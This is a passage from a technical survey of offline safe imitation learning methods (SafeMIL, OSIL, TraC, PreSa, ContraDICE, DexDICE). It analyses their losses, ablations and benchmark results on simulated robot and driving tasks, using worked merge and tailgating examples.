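Weighting whole trajectories also lowers the weight of the steps that lead to a violation. In the earlier example with the truck, 40% of archived drivers close in and then tailgate, compared with 10% of safe drivers. If ĉ is 1 for tailgating and 0 otherwise, every step in a recording that ends in tailgating gets a weight of about 0.14, including the step where the driver closed in. The cloned policy then closes in 8% of the time, compared with 40% if each step had a weight of 1 − ĉ and 21% with SafeDICE's flow constraint.

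Trajectory weights also have the disadvantage of discarding the eight lawful minutes of the red-light recording along with the ninth. Another disadvantage is that they don't reduce the weight of risky behavior that happens to end safely. If the truck sped up half the time, closing in would lead to tailgating only in the other half. Recordings where the car closed in without tailgating would keep their full weight, and the policy would close in 27% of the time.

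### What the ablations found

Burnwal and colleagues varied the bag size, the segment length and the type of weight on two tasks, Swimmer (a simulated swimming robot with a speed limit) and Point-Goal1 (a version of the Goal navigation task).

On Swimmer, the policy's cost fell as K rose from 1 toward 128 and then leveled off, while the return stayed reasonable. This is expected from the averages argument, but part of the improvement may come from larger bags giving the network more data per update. If the batch size stayed at 32, as listed in the paper's settings, each update used 4,096 segments from each dataset with K = 128 and only 32 with K = 1.

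Bag size had little effect on Point-Goal1. Larger bags were marginally safer, but so were the smallest ones (K = 1 and K = 8), so there is no clear trend. This is possibly because violations are rarer on Point-Goal1. Unsafe demonstrations had an average cost of 88 there and 167 on Swimmer, so a short segment from Point-Goal1 is less likely to contain a violation. Most score differences would then be small, and bags and single pairs give nearly the same loss when the differences are small.

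Changing the segment length between 1, 5 and 10 steps with K = 128 made little difference on either task, although longer segments were slightly safer on Point-Goal1. The single-step result weakens the case for learning from whole trajectories, since the policies were about as safe even though a bag of 128 separate steps contains no information about which steps came from the same recording. The formula for the gap explains why this can happen, since with large bags the loss depends only on how often each step occurs in the two datasets. DWBC and SafeDICE use the same information, and SafeMIL differs mainly in its loss, which no longer requires the unsafe share.

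Trajectory weights and step weights also performed similarly. Step weights were slightly better on Swimmer and trajectory weights on Point-Goal1. The truck example would suggest a larger difference in tasks where an action that looks safe leads to a violation later.

SafeMIL learned safer policies than the ranking baseline on four of the six benchmark tasks, but the two methods differ in cloning weights as well as bags. The runs with K = 1 isolate the effect of bags better, and they showed a clear benefit on only one of the two tasks. In OSIL, Burnwal and colleagues dropped the bags and applied the same ranking loss to single trajectories.

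## Contrastive representations and an explicit cost constraint

In OSIL, as in SafeMIL, Burnwal and colleagues learn a cost by comparing trajectories. SafeMIL uses the learned cost to weight archived trajectories for cloning, while OSIL uses it to train a second network that predicts the long-run cost of each action. They then penalize the policy for choosing costly actions.

They argue that real trajectories span a range of costs, whereas SafeDICE sorts them into safe and unsafe. The mixture equation can still hold, because we can subtract the most reckless drivers and call everyone else d_P. But, as before, the policy is only as safe as the average remaining driver. If half of those drivers never cut in at the merge and the other half do so 10% of the time, even a perfect subtraction gives a policy that cuts in 5% of the time. A learner that can estimate costs could cut in less often.

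### Two losses, one of which ignores the safety label

OSIL's cost model consists of an encoder that turns each state-action pair into a unit vector z and a linear model that turns z into a cost ĉ between 0 and 1. Training minimizes the sum of two losses on short segments sampled from both datasets. The segments are 5 steps long in the main experiments.

The contrastive loss trains the encoder to give steps from the same segment similar vectors. For a step t, it is the average over the other steps t′ in its segment of

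−log[exp(z_t · z_t′/0.1) / Σ_k exp(z_t · z_k/0.1)],

where k runs over all the other steps in the batch. The dot product z_t · z_t′ is 1 if the two vectors point the same way and −1 if they point in opposite directions. Dividing by 0.1, the "temperature", magnifies the differences. (The printed formula also includes step t itself in the sum, which raises the loss but doesn't change which vectors it pulls together.)

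This formula comes from *Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2020), in which all examples with the same class label count as matches. OSIL instead treats each segment as its own class, so the loss pushes apart two tailgating segments from different unsafe demonstrations, just as it does a tailgating segment and a lawful one.

The safety information comes from the previous section's Bradley-Terry ranking loss, log(1 + exp(Ĉ_U − Ĉ_N)), where Ĉ_U and Ĉ_N are the total learned costs of an unlabeled and an unsafe trajectory.

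A batch of two segments with two steps each shows how the losses work together. In the unsafe segment, a driver closes in on a truck and then tailgates it. In the archived segment, a driver hangs back and then keeps a safe distance. Suppose the vectors lie in a plane, each described by an angle, and the linear model computes the cost as ½(1 − sin(angle)).

| Step | Segment | Angle at first | Cost at first | Angle later | Cost later |
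|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close in | Unsafe | 0° | 0.50 | −30° | 0.75 |
| Tailgate | Unsafe | −60° | 0.93 | −60° | 0.93 |
| Hang back | Unlabeled | 20° | 0.33 | 20° | 0.33 |
| Keep distance | Unlabeled | 80° | 0.01 | 80° | 0.01 |

At first, the encoder gives closing in nearly the same vector as hanging back. The dot product of these two is 0.94, while closing in and tailgating have a dot product of only 0.50. The contrastive loss for closing in is therefore high:

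−log[exp(5.0)/(exp(5.0) + exp(9.4) + exp(1.7))] = 4.4.

Rotating the closing-in vector to −30° lowers this loss to 0.1. It also raises the cost of closing in from 0.50 to 0.75, which lowers the ranking loss from 0.29 to 0.23.

If we swap the labels of the two segments, every contrastive loss stays the same, but the initial ranking loss rises from 0.29 to 1.38. The model can therefore learn that tailgating is worse than keeping a distance only from the ranking loss. The contrastive loss spreads this difference in cost to neighboring steps, because similar vectors get similar costs. That helps if the earlier step led to the violation, but if a driver was driving lawfully just before running a red light, the model also assigns some of the cost to the lawful step.

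In experiments on six DSRL tasks, removing the contrastive loss raised the policy's average cost on every task except Swimmer, and keeping it did not reduce the return. Burnwal and colleagues don't explain the exception, but the two datasets had unusually similar average costs on Swimmer. Unsafe demonstrations averaged 155 and archived trajectories 110, a ratio of 1.4, compared with 1.9 to 4.9 on the other tasks. The ranking loss may have provided too weak a signal for the contrastive loss to spread.

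Another experiment varied the segment length from 2 to 30 steps on Point-Circle2, where a robot circles inside a boundary. Shorter segments gave better results and reduced training time. A likely reason is that steps far apart in a long segment often have little in common, and the loss pulls them together anyway.

### Predicting what an action will cost later

The second network, called a cost critic, estimates Q_c(s, a), the total discounted cost of taking action a in state s and then following the current policy π. Training minimizes the squared difference between Q_c(s, a) and

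ĉ(s, a) + γ Q_c(s′, π(s′))

over the archived steps, where s′ is the next state. The estimate for each state thus draws on the estimate for the next, which gradually carries the cost of a violation back to the actions that led to it.

The critic handles chance outcomes better than SafeMIL's trajectory weights do. In the earlier example where the truck speeds up half the time, the critic averages over both outcomes, so if tailgating costs 1, it assigns closing in a cost of 0.5 regardless of how a particular recording ended. Because its training loss is squared, the critic learns the correct average even though each archived step records only one outcome. SafeDICE's exponential weights lack this property.

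However, like UNIQ's Q-function, the critic can be wrong about actions that aren't in the archive, and a policy trained to lower cost will tend to choose actions whose costs the critic underestimates. OSIL relies on cloning to keep the policy from choosing them.

### Why the return objective becomes cloning

The constrained problem asks for the highest return within a cost limit, but OSIL has no rewards to maximize. Burnwal and colleagues therefore derive a lower bound on the return of any policy π:

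J_r(π) ≥ J_r(π_U) − (2ε/(1 − γ)) √(max_s KL(π_U(·|s) ‖ π(·|s))).

Here π_U is the policy that generated the archive, and ε is the most that a single action can change the long-run reward compared with following π. If π_U earns a high return, a policy that stays close to it should too.

The proof has three steps. A standard identity first writes the difference in return, J_r(π_U) − J_r(π), as the sum of the advantages of π_U's actions over those of π, in the states that π_U visits. In each state, this advantage is at most 2ε times the total variation distance between the two policies. Pinsker's inequality then bounds that distance by the square root of half the KL divergence. (Burnwal and colleagues drop the half, which makes the bound looser.)

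The bound gives a reason to stay close to the archive's policy, but it is too loose to guarantee that a much safer policy will still perform the task well. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, γ is 0.99 and ε is 1, so no discounted return can exceed 100. At the merge, the KL divergence from the archive's policy to the safe policy is 0.35. If every state were like the merge, the bound would guarantee only that the safe policy's return is at most 200 × √0.35, or 118, below the archive's. With the missing factor of 1/2 restored under the square root, the figure is 84.

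Burnwal and colleagues next replace the maximum over states with an average over the archive, since it is impractical to control the divergence in every possible state. They present this as an approximation and concede that the divergence may remain large in rarely visited states. In fact, their own proof supports the average directly. It sums over the states that π_U visits and takes the maximum only at a later step. If we skip that step and use the fact that an average of square roots is never more than the square root of the average, we get the same bound with

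√(E_{s∼d_U}[KL(π_U(·|s) ‖ π(·|s))])

in place of the maximum. The replacement therefore costs nothing as far as return is concerned.

Divergence in rare states matters more for safety, because a near-collision may take up one step in ten thousand and still account for most of a driver's cost. Burnwal and colleagues consider large divergences in rare states acceptable because the agent is unlikely to encounter them.

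The average KL divergence equals the average of −log π(a|s) over the archive plus a constant, so minimizing it is ordinary behavioral cloning.

### A penalty without a budget

OSIL's final policy loss adds the critic's estimate to the cloning loss:

E_U[−log π(a|s)] + λ E_{ρ_0}[Q_c(s, π(s))],

where λ sets the strength of the penalty and ρ_0 is the distribution of starting states. At the merge, which has only one state, we can solve this exactly. The ranking loss gives costs of about 0 for yielding, 0.20 for keeping speed and 1 for cutting in, and the best policies are as follows.

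| Penalty, λ | Yield | Keep speed | Cut in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain cloning) | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.31 |
| 1 | 0.52 | 0.30 | 0.18 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| 10 | 0.85 | 0.12 | 0.03 |

No value recovers the safe policy exactly, but a strong enough penalty makes cutting in as rare as we like.

The original problem has a cost budget b, but the loss doesn't include it. A standard Lagrangian method would raise λ while the policy's cost exceeds b and lower it once the cost is below b. OSIL doesn't adjust λ this way, so it discourages cost without enforcing a limit. A budget would be hard to use anyway because ĉ has no fixed units, so a limit of 25 violations doesn't translate into a limit on the total of ĉ.

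OSIL instead adjusts λ by comparing the policy's actions with the archive's:

λ = λ̄ / average of exp(Q_c(s_0, a_0) − Q_c(s_0, π(s_0))).

Here s_0 is a starting state, a_0 is the recorded action in that state, and λ̄ is a constant the developer chooses. λ is 2.7 times λ̄ if the cost of the policy's action is 1 higher than that of the recorded action, and 0.37 times λ̄ if it is 1 lower.

On Point-Circle2, Burnwal and colleagues compared this rule with a fixed λ at five settings from 0.0001 to 0.1. The adaptive rule consistently produced safer policies, though its results were sensitive to λ̄. For the main experiments, they set λ̄ to 0.01 on tasks with a speed limit and 0.005 on navigation tasks. These values are not as small as they look, because Q_c can reach almost 100 over a long run. A developer would have the same difficulty choosing λ̄ as choosing DWBC's η.

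Both formulas use the critic only in starting states. This states the constraint correctly, because the expected cost from the start covers the whole run. However, it is a weak way to train the policy, because the gradient of Q_c(s_0, π(s_0)) changes the action in s_0 and treats the policy's later actions as fixed.

Suppose every drive begins in a parking lot, where the only option is to pull out, and the driver meets the truck ten minutes later. If the policy stored each state's actions separately, the penalty would never affect what it does behind the truck. The policy would close in 40% of the time, like the archive's drivers. The rule for λ wouldn't detect this, since the policy takes the same first action as those drivers.

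OSIL's policies did become much safer than clones in the experiments. This may be because a neural network shares parameters across states, so a change at the start can carry over to later states. The program may also have applied the penalty to more states than the formula does. *TD3+BC*, an offline reinforcement learning method with a similar loss, applies its critic in every recorded state, and doing the same in OSIL would be the natural correction.

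### Does the archive already perform well?

Cloning can substitute for maximizing return only if the archived trajectories have high returns. Burnwal and colleagues call this assumption a key limitation. Their experiments satisfied it because they used DSRL's recorded rewards to keep only trajectories above 50% on the reward scale. On Point-Circle2, this left 673 of the 895 trajectories that Seo and colleagues count in the full dataset.

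Seo and colleagues' classification shows that the raw data vary enough that someone with an unsorted archive can't assume high returns. For each task, they set the threshold for good performance so that a tenth of the safe trajectories meet it. On OSIL's six tasks, 14% to 46% of all trajectories meet it, and only 3% to 7% are both safe and good performers. Their threshold differs from OSIL's filter, so these figures don't show how much OSIL's archive would have changed without filtering.

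Burnwal and colleagues treat the filtered archive's return as a proxy for the maximum achievable, but the unsafe demonstrations had higher average returns on all six tasks. On Walker2d, the unsafe demonstrations averaged 4,007 and the archive averaged 2,810. Some of that difference presumably comes from obeying the speed limit, and some may come from the average archived trajectory being less skilled.

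If the archived demonstrations performed the task poorly, cloning would lead OSIL to copy that behavior, and the cost penalty could then favor it. For example, a car that never leaves the parking lot commits no violations, so a learner without rewards could be trained to imitate it.

Burnwal and colleagues added low-reward trajectories to both the unsafe set and the archive on Point-Circle2 and Point-Goal1, and none of the methods learned a safe policy. The researchers attribute the failure mainly to the unsafe set having too few examples to cover both dangerous and merely ineffective behavior. Because the test changed both datasets, it doesn't show whether OSIL could learn a safe policy if only the archive contained low-reward trajectories.

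### How much the learned cost loses

To see how much errors in ĉ hurt performance, Burnwal and colleagues also trained OSIL with the true costs. On the three tasks with a speed limit, the results were nearly identical to those with learned costs. On Point-Circle2, the true costs gave a better policy. On Point-Goal1 and Point-Button1 (a button-pressing task), the learned costs gave low-cost policies with lower returns, which suggests that ĉ also penalized some harmless behavior.

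They then compared the predicted and true total costs of the archived trajectories. The model recovered the true totals on Walker2d, Ant and Point-Circle2, but only partly on Swimmer, Point-Goal1 and Point-Button1. Swimmer's policy was still as good as the one trained with true costs, while Point-Circle2's was worse than its true-cost counterpart, so accurate totals were neither necessary nor sufficient for a good policy. One explanation is that the model can predict the right total while assigning the cost to the wrong steps, and the critic needs a signal that identifies the dangerous steps.

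### Applying the contrast to the policy itself

Other researchers skip the cost model and train the policy directly to make good trajectories likely and bad ones unlikely. TraC, which Gong et al. introduced for offline safe reinforcement learning, needs the total reward and total cost of every trajectory and a cost limit. It doesn't need rewards or costs for each step, but it still requires far more labels than a few recordings marked unsafe.

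TraC uses the totals to build two sets. The desirable set contains the safe trajectories with the highest returns, typically the top 25% or 50%. The undesirable set contains all the unsafe trajectories and, on some tasks, the safe ones with the lowest returns. The policy then serves as its own classifier. Each trajectory gets a score

ψ = β Σ_t γ^t log[π(a_t|s_t)/π_ref(a_t|s_t)],

where π_ref is a clone of the whole dataset and β is a constant. The score is positive if the policy makes the recorded actions more likely, on balance, than the clone does. Apart from weights, the loss is log(1 + exp(−ψ)) for a desirable trajectory and log(1 + exp(ψ)) for an undesirable one.

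This avoids the runaway penalty that sent the car backwards down the ramp in the earlier example. An undesirable trajectory pushes the policy away with a strength proportional to 1/(1 + exp(−ψ)), which falls from 0.5 when ψ is 0 to 0.007 when ψ is −5. The pull of a desirable trajectory grows toward its full strength as the policy moves away from it. A car heading backwards would be far from both kinds of trajectory, so the pull would be stronger than the push.

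The correction depends on desirable trajectories. When Gong et al. trained TraC on undesirable ones alone, the policies usually had very low returns and sometimes very high costs. Hoang and colleagues found the same when they trained UNIQ without the archive. TraC also needs to start from the cloned policy. Without that pretraining, its average cost on eight tasks rose from 0.52 to 2.71, on a scale where 1 is the limit, and its average normalized return fell from 0.61 to 0.12.

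On nine simulated driving tasks, TraC trained on both sets had an average return of 0.53, compared with 0.18 for cloning the safe trajectories alone, at about the same cost. Part of this gain may come from choosing the better safe trajectories, which also requires reward labels.

Seo and colleagues tested TraC with inferred labels. They estimated the rewards and costs using classifiers trained on ten demonstrations known to be safe and ten known to perform well. TraC met the cost limit on 29 of 38 tasks, compared with 30 when it used true labels, but its average return on the driving tasks was only 0.23. The evaluation procedures differ, so this isn't exactly comparable with Gong et al.'s 0.53, but Seo and colleagues also conclude that TraC loses much of its return with inferred labels.

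TraC scores the whole trajectory, so an undesirable recording pushes the policy away from every step in it, including the eight lawful minutes before the red light. Desirable recordings of similar driving can offset this. *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (2026) objects to treating every step alike because failed trajectories often contain long stretches of correct behavior. Its method tries to detect where a trajectory goes wrong and pushes the policy away from only that part.

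Gong, Varakantham and Kumar (2025), in *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback*, replaced the numerical totals with simpler judgments. Their method, PreSa, uses pairs of short segments, with a judgment of which segment in each pair does the task better and a label of safe or unsafe for each segment. PreSa trains the policy to rank the better segment higher, provided the same kind of score classifies segments as safe or unsafe with an average probability of at least δ. Unlike OSIL's λ, the multiplier on this condition rises while the policy falls short of it. However, the condition applies to recorded segments and doesn't limit what the policy will do on the road.

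Raising δ from 0.55 to 0.95 made the policies safer. On a task where a drone flies in circles, the cost fell from 2.21 to 0.72 and the return from 0.60 to 0.54.

OSIL learns a cost model first. Gong and colleagues argue against this because the model's errors accumulate over a long run. They compared PreSa with a two-stage method that learns reward and cost models from human feedback, then trains a policy under a cost limit. In two simulated driving tasks with real human labels, PreSa drove safely in 87% of runs at an intersection and 83% of runs on a U-turn, compared with 70% and 55% for the two-stage method.

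This is evidence against that two-stage method more than against cost models in general. The methods also differ in how they train the policy, and each figure comes from only 30 runs. OSIL's test with true costs better isolates the effect of the cost model, and on half of its tasks the cost model's errors made almost no difference. PreSa's benchmark tests also used 10,000 labeled pairs, with many segments marked safe, while OSIL had 50 trajectories marked unsafe and none marked safe.

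## Adding demonstrations known to be safe

With only unsafe labels, the data at the merge are consistent with any unsafe share up to 0.443, so the safe drivers' rate of cutting in could be anywhere from zero to 31%.

A few merges by drivers known to be safe would narrow this range a lot. If safe drivers cut in with probability p, the mixture equation gives α = (0.31 − p)/(0.70 − p). Ten merges by safe drivers contain at most one cut-in 91% of the time. The estimate of α is then 0.44 with no cut-ins or 0.35 with one, both close to the true 0.4. Two recent methods therefore require some good examples. ContraDICE combines expert demonstrations with undesirable ones, while DexDICE replaces the unsafe labels with two other kinds of labels.

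### Imitating an expert while avoiding bad examples

Hoang and colleagues introduced ContraDICE in *Learning What to Do and What Not To Do*. If d_E is the expert's occupancy distribution, the method solves

minimize KL(d ‖ d_E) − λ KL(d ‖ d_N)

under the Bellman flow constraint, where λ sets the strength of avoidance. The expert term can offset the unbounded avoidance term, as the expanded objective shows:

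(1 − λ) Σ d log d − Σ d (log d_E − λ log d_N).

The second sum is linear in d and d log d is convex, so the whole objective is convex if λ is at most 1, meaning that the expert counts at least as much as the bad examples. At λ = 1, only the linear part remains, and the problem becomes ordinary offline reinforcement learning with the reward log(d_E/d_N). Above 1, the objective is concave and the derivation fails. This condition is specific to KL. With other divergences, the objective can be concave wherever the expert never goes, however small λ is.

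With the running example's safe policy as the expert, the merge has an exact solution, proportional to (d_E/d_N^λ)^(1/(1−λ)).

| Avoidance, λ | Yield | Keep speed | Cut in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (expert only) | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| 0.2 | 0.69 | 0.29 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 0.85 | 0.15 | 0.00 |
| 0.8 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

If the densities are known exactly, the expert demonstrations already determine the expert's policy, and avoiding the bad examples moves the learner away from it. The bad examples can therefore help only if the expert is imperfect or there are too few expert demonstrations to estimate d_E well.

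Two discriminators estimate d_E/d_U and d_N/d_U, and a Q-function then turns these ratios into cloning weights. The exact loss contains an exponential, as SafeDICE's does, and Hoang and colleagues replace it with a linear lower bound to make training more stable. The linear loss alone has no minimum, because raising every Q-value by k changes it by (1 − γ)k(1 − m), where m is the sum of (d_E/d_N^λ)^(1/(1−λ)) over all state-action pairs. This sum exceeds 1 whenever λ is positive and the two policies differ (it is 4.2 at the merge with λ = 0.5), so the loss keeps falling as k grows. The algorithm also includes a squared penalty on the implied reward, which gives the loss a minimum.

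### What the bad examples added

Hoang and colleagues tested ContraDICE on 18 datasets from D4RL, a public collection for offline reinforcement learning. The learner had one expert trajectory, 10 or 25 undesirable trajectories, and an archive that mixed low-skill trajectories with some expert ones. On a scale where random behavior scores 0 and a reference expert scores 100, ContraDICE averaged 94. Without the undesirable trajectories (λ = 0) it averaged 79, and the best earlier method for expert and unlabeled data averaged 57. SafeDICE, which had the undesirable trajectories but no expert one, averaged 20.

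Adding undesirable runs raised the average score on all 18 datasets, by between 0.3 points on a door-opening task and 58 points on an object-moving task. But the results are weak evidence about safety, because "undesirable" meant unskilled in these tests and nobody measured safety. An unskilled run, such as one where a robot falls over, differs from an expert's almost throughout, while an unsafe run may differ only briefly, as when a driver runs one red light but otherwise drives normally.

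Some of the gain may come from sharper weighting rather than from the labels. On the walking tasks, the archive held a full dataset of low-skill runs and only 30 expert ones, so d_N was probably close to d_U. If the two are equal, the weight on each archived step becomes (d_E/d_U)^(1/(1−λ)). With λ = 0.5, this is the square of the weight that the expert trajectory alone would give. Running ContraDICE with random archived runs in place of the labeled ones would show how much this sharpening contributes. Hoang and colleagues also chose λ separately for each task, although they report good results over a broad range. *DualCOIL*, a later version of the work, keeps the same objective and convexity condition.

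### Separate demonstrations of safety and skill

Demonstrations that are both safe and high-return can be rare. On PointCircle1, another of DSRL's circling tasks, Seo and colleagues classify 19% of the trajectories as safe and 72% as high-return, but only 2% as both. A reviewer picking trajectories at random would have to check about 500 to find ten that are both, compared with about 50 to find ten safe ones and about 14 to find ten high-return ones.

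DexDICE therefore uses one set of safe demonstrations, which may be slow, and one set of high-return demonstrations, which may break the rules. With d_S and d_H as their occupancy distributions, it solves

minimize KL(d ‖ d_H)  subject to d(s, a) = 0 wherever d_S(s, a) = 0,

again with the Bellman flow constraint. The set of state-action pairs where d_S is positive is called its support. This support constraint limits where the policy may go, but not how often it goes there.

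Suppose cautious drivers at the merge yield 90% of the time, keep speed 10% and never cut in, and the unsafe drivers in the running example get places faster. DexDICE takes the fast drivers' probabilities of 0.10 for yielding, 0.20 for keeping speed and 0.70 for cutting in, removes cutting in and rescales the rest. The resulting policy yields a third of the time and keeps speed two thirds. Minimizing KL(d ‖ d_H) + KL(d ‖ d_S) instead would give a policy that yields 68% of the time, because it also imitates how often the cautious drivers yield. Seo and colleagues found the same difference in a gridworld small enough to solve exactly. Staying close to slow safe demonstrations lowered return, while the support constraint did not.

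The training loss follows the same derivation as SafeDICE's, with log(d_H/d_U) as the reward and a multiplier that raises the weight of every permitted step.

### How DexDICE decides what is permitted

In a continuous task, DexDICE has to estimate the support. A discriminator scores each step by d_S/d_U, and the method rejects any step that scores below a cutoff. It sets the cutoff so that slightly less than a fraction κ of the steps in the safe demonstrations fall below it. The benchmark runs use κ = 0.01.

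The choice of κ matters if the safe demonstrations contain occasional unsafe steps. The running example's safe drivers cut in 5% of the time. If they supply the safe demonstrations and κ is 0.01, the policy is allowed to cut in, and it does so 70% of the time, like the fast drivers. A κ above 0.05 rules out cutting in. But if the cautious drivers supply the safe demonstrations, a κ above 0.10 also rules out keeping speed, so the policy always yields. κ therefore has to be above the share of unsafe steps in the safe demonstrations and below the share of efficient steps.

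Seo and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, an ideal policy confined to the estimated support never enters the unsafe region, with probability at least 1 − δ. One condition is that no step in the safe demonstrations is unsafe. DSRL's safe trajectories don't guarantee this, since they only have to stay under a total cost of 20, 40 or 80, depending on the task. Another condition is

κ > κ_0 + √(log(2/δ)/(2n)),

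where κ_0 is the share of safe steps that even an ideal discriminator scores low and n is the number of independent safe steps. For ten recordings of 1,000 steps each and δ = 0.05, the square root is 0.0136. That is already more than 0.01, so the theorem wouldn't cover the benchmark setting even if successive steps were independent.

The trained policy also differs from the ideal one because it draws actions from a bell curve, which never excludes an action. On six tasks, 15% of its steps fell outside the estimated support. Adjusting each action toward the support before executing it reduced that share to 0.9% and lowered the average return only from 0.65 to 0.62. The average cost, which has a limit of 1, fell from 0.45 to 0.36.

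### Results on DSRL

Seo and colleagues compared methods on 38 DSRL tasks, giving the learner ten safe trajectories, ten high-return ones and the full dataset without labels. A method counts as safe on a task if its average cost is within the limit.

| Method | Safe on | Highest return among safe methods on | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning the high-return demonstrations | 5 tasks | 1 task | 0.55 |
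| TraC with inferred labels | 29 tasks | 9 tasks | 0.23 |
| DemoDICE, reweighting the safe demonstrations | 32 tasks | 9 tasks | 0.32 |
| DexDICE | 31 tasks | 19 tasks | 0.45 |

(Methods within one standard error of the best share first place.) DexDICE was therefore about as safe as the DemoDICE variant but achieved a higher return, as the merge example would suggest.

SafeDICE, which learned from unsafe demonstrations, was safe on only 18 tasks. Seo and colleagues attribute this to the unsafe demonstrations not covering every kind of unsafe behavior. The two methods differ in more than their labels, so the gap between their results doesn't show how much the safe demonstrations alone helped.

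In a separate test on six tasks, DexDICE did poorly when given only two safe demonstrations but stayed safe with six or more. It also did poorly when only 5% of the high-return demonstrations were safe, since the safe and high-return sets then had little behavior in common. If they have none in common, the problem has no useful solution, because all the high-return behavior is unsafe.

### The mobile-robot test

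Seo and colleagues also trained a wheeled robot to drive to a goal past two obstacles. One operator steered it by joystick through 114 runs, which together formed the unlabeled archive. Ten of these runs were deliberately fast and possibly unsafe, and ten were slow and careful. The robot sensed obstacles with a laser scanner, and the researchers counted a violation whenever an obstacle came within 0.65 meters, slightly more than the robot's 0.62-meter radius. They tested each method in ten trials.

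| Method | Reached the goal | Average time to goal | Time spent too close |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning the careful runs | 8 of 10 | 36.0 s | 3.8% |
| Cloning only steps the safety filter accepts | 6 of 10 | 15.8 s | 6.4% |
| FISOR, an offline safe learning method, with inferred costs | 8 of 10 | 16.9 s | 4.9% |
| DemoDICE, using the whole archive | 8 of 10 | 15.9 s | 0.7% |
| DexDICE | 10 of 10 | 16.9 s | 0.0% |

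DexDICE was more than twice as fast as the policy cloned from the careful runs, and safer too. The cloned policy wasn't always safe even though it copied safe driving, probably because small errors took the robot to places where the operator never drove.

Ten trials per method are too few to show whether DexDICE is more reliable than DemoDICE. If both had the same success rate, two failures in twenty trials would both be DemoDICE's about a quarter of the time. DexDICE's ten successes in ten trials are also compatible with a failure rate as high as 26%. The test used only one arena and did not include a method that learns from unsafe labels. It set κ to 0.2, far above the benchmark value, and the researchers screened policies in a simulator matched to the robot before running them on it.

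### What each kind of label determines

The mixture equation shows what each labeling scheme could determine at the merge with unlimited data.

| Labels added to the archive | Determined | Still unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | The unsafe policy | The safe policy, with α anywhere from 0 to 0.44 |
| Safe | The safe policy | The unsafe policy, with α anywhere from 0.33 to 1 |
| Unsafe and safe | Both policies and α = 0.4 | Which safe actions perform best |
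| Safe and high-return | Which of the fast drivers' actions are permitted | Whether actions missing from the safe set are really unsafe |

Safe and unsafe labels give the same ranking of actions by safety. Dividing the mixture equation by d_U gives (1 − α) d_P/d_U + α d_N/d_U = 1, so an action that is more common among safe drivers than in the archive must be less common among unsafe drivers than in the archive.

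Safe and unsafe labels lead to opposite mistakes about behavior missing from the demonstrations. As before, a learner with unsafe labels treats stopping dead on the ramp as safe if no labeled driver does it. A learner with safe labels treats it as unsafe, but it also treats steering around a broken-down truck as unsafe if no safe driver had to do so. Where a violation is far worse than a delay, ruling out a safe action is usually less harmful than allowing an unsafe one.

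The table assumes that the labeled safe drivers behave like the safe drivers in the archive. If the labeled safe demonstrations come from the cautious drivers instead, solving the mixture equation for α gives 0.63 from yielding, 1.9 from keeping speed and 0.44 from cutting in. No single value of α fits all three actions, so the labels can no longer determine it. DexDICE avoids this problem by using the safe demonstrations only to decide what is permitted.

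### Whether the extra labels are worth their price

Researchers who use only unsafe labels reply that good demonstrations are scarce. In presenting UNIQ, Hoang and colleagues note that expert or near-expert demonstrations may be unavailable or insufficient, and their later version assumes there are none. Violations, by contrast, are often recorded anyway, as in the crash recordings that Jang and colleagues cite. Safe recordings are also harder to check. A reviewer can label a drive unsafe as soon as it runs a red light, but has to watch the whole drive to label it safe. Labeling it expert also requires judging skill.

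However, ContraDICE needed only one expert trajectory, and DexDICE needed ten safe and ten fast ones. An operator can record ten careful runs of a robot in one arena in a few minutes. Ten careful drives through a city would leave out most situations that a car has to handle, and DexDICE would rule out much of what the drives omit. The effort needed to collect enough safe demonstrations therefore depends mainly on how varied the task is. Neither Hoang and colleagues nor Seo and colleagues compared the labeling schemes at equal cost, a comparison that a developer with a fixed budget would need.

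## What the benchmark comparisons show about safety and task performance

Four papers compare methods that learn from demonstrations labeled unsafe and an unlabeled archive, and their results for SafeDICE conflict. Jang and colleagues, who introduced SafeDICE, found it the safest imitation method on all five of their tasks. In the later papers on UNIQ, SafeMIL and OSIL, it was often little safer than behavior cloning on the whole archive.

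### The tasks

All four papers use simulated robots that must stay within a physical limit or avoid hazards. Jang and colleagues took three tasks from the Real-World RL suite (RWRL). In Cartpole, a cart has to swing up a pole while staying within part of the track. In Walker and Quadruped, a robot has to walk while keeping its joint speeds under a limit. Their other two tasks come from Safety Gym. In Goal, a robot drives to a series of targets, and in Button, it presses a series of buttons. In both, it incurs a cost when it enters a hazard zone or touches an obstacle.

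Hoang and colleagues ran Goal and Button with two robots, the simple Point and the harder-to-control Car. They also tested two running robots, Cheetah and Ant, with speed limits. Burnwal and colleagues used the same six DSRL tasks for both SafeMIL and OSIL. Three have speed limits (Walker2d, Swimmer and Ant), and three are navigation tasks (Point-Circle2, Point-Goal1 and Point-Button1). In Point-Circle2, return conflicts directly with safety because the robot earns most by circling close to a boundary it must not cross.

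### How the researchers made safe and unsafe data

Jang and colleagues trained two policies for each task, one that ignored cost and one that took it into account, and recorded demonstrations from both. The labeled unsafe demonstrations for Safety Gym must have come from the policy that ignored cost, since their average cost on Goal is 108, compared with 14 for the safe demonstrations, although one sentence in the paper says they came from the safe policy. Hoang and colleagues also recorded demonstrations from two trained policies, but they labeled only trajectories that broke the cost limit.

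The SafeMIL and OSIL data come from the trajectories in *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*. Burnwal and colleagues kept the high-return trajectories and labeled 50 high-cost ones as unsafe. SafeMIL's archive contains only trajectories from the lowest-cost and highest-cost quarters, while OSIL's covers the full range.

| | SafeDICE paper | UNIQ paper | SafeMIL paper | OSIL paper |
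|---|---|---|---|---|
| Archive | Two policies | Two policies | Lowest and highest costs | All costs |
| Unlabeled trajectories in the main tests | 2,000 to 5,000 | 1,700 to 3,200 | 200 | 673 on Circle2 |
| Discriminator learning rate | 0.0003 | 0.0001 | 0.00001 | 0.00001 |
| SafeDICE's gradient penalty | 0.1 | Original program | 10 | 10 |

### What the scores measure

All four papers report average return, average cost and a CVaR cost for the worst 10% or 20% of runs. Jang and colleagues also report how often a run exceeds the cost limit. They evaluated each trained policy on 500 runs, while Burnwal and colleagues used 50. Most results are averages over five trained policies.

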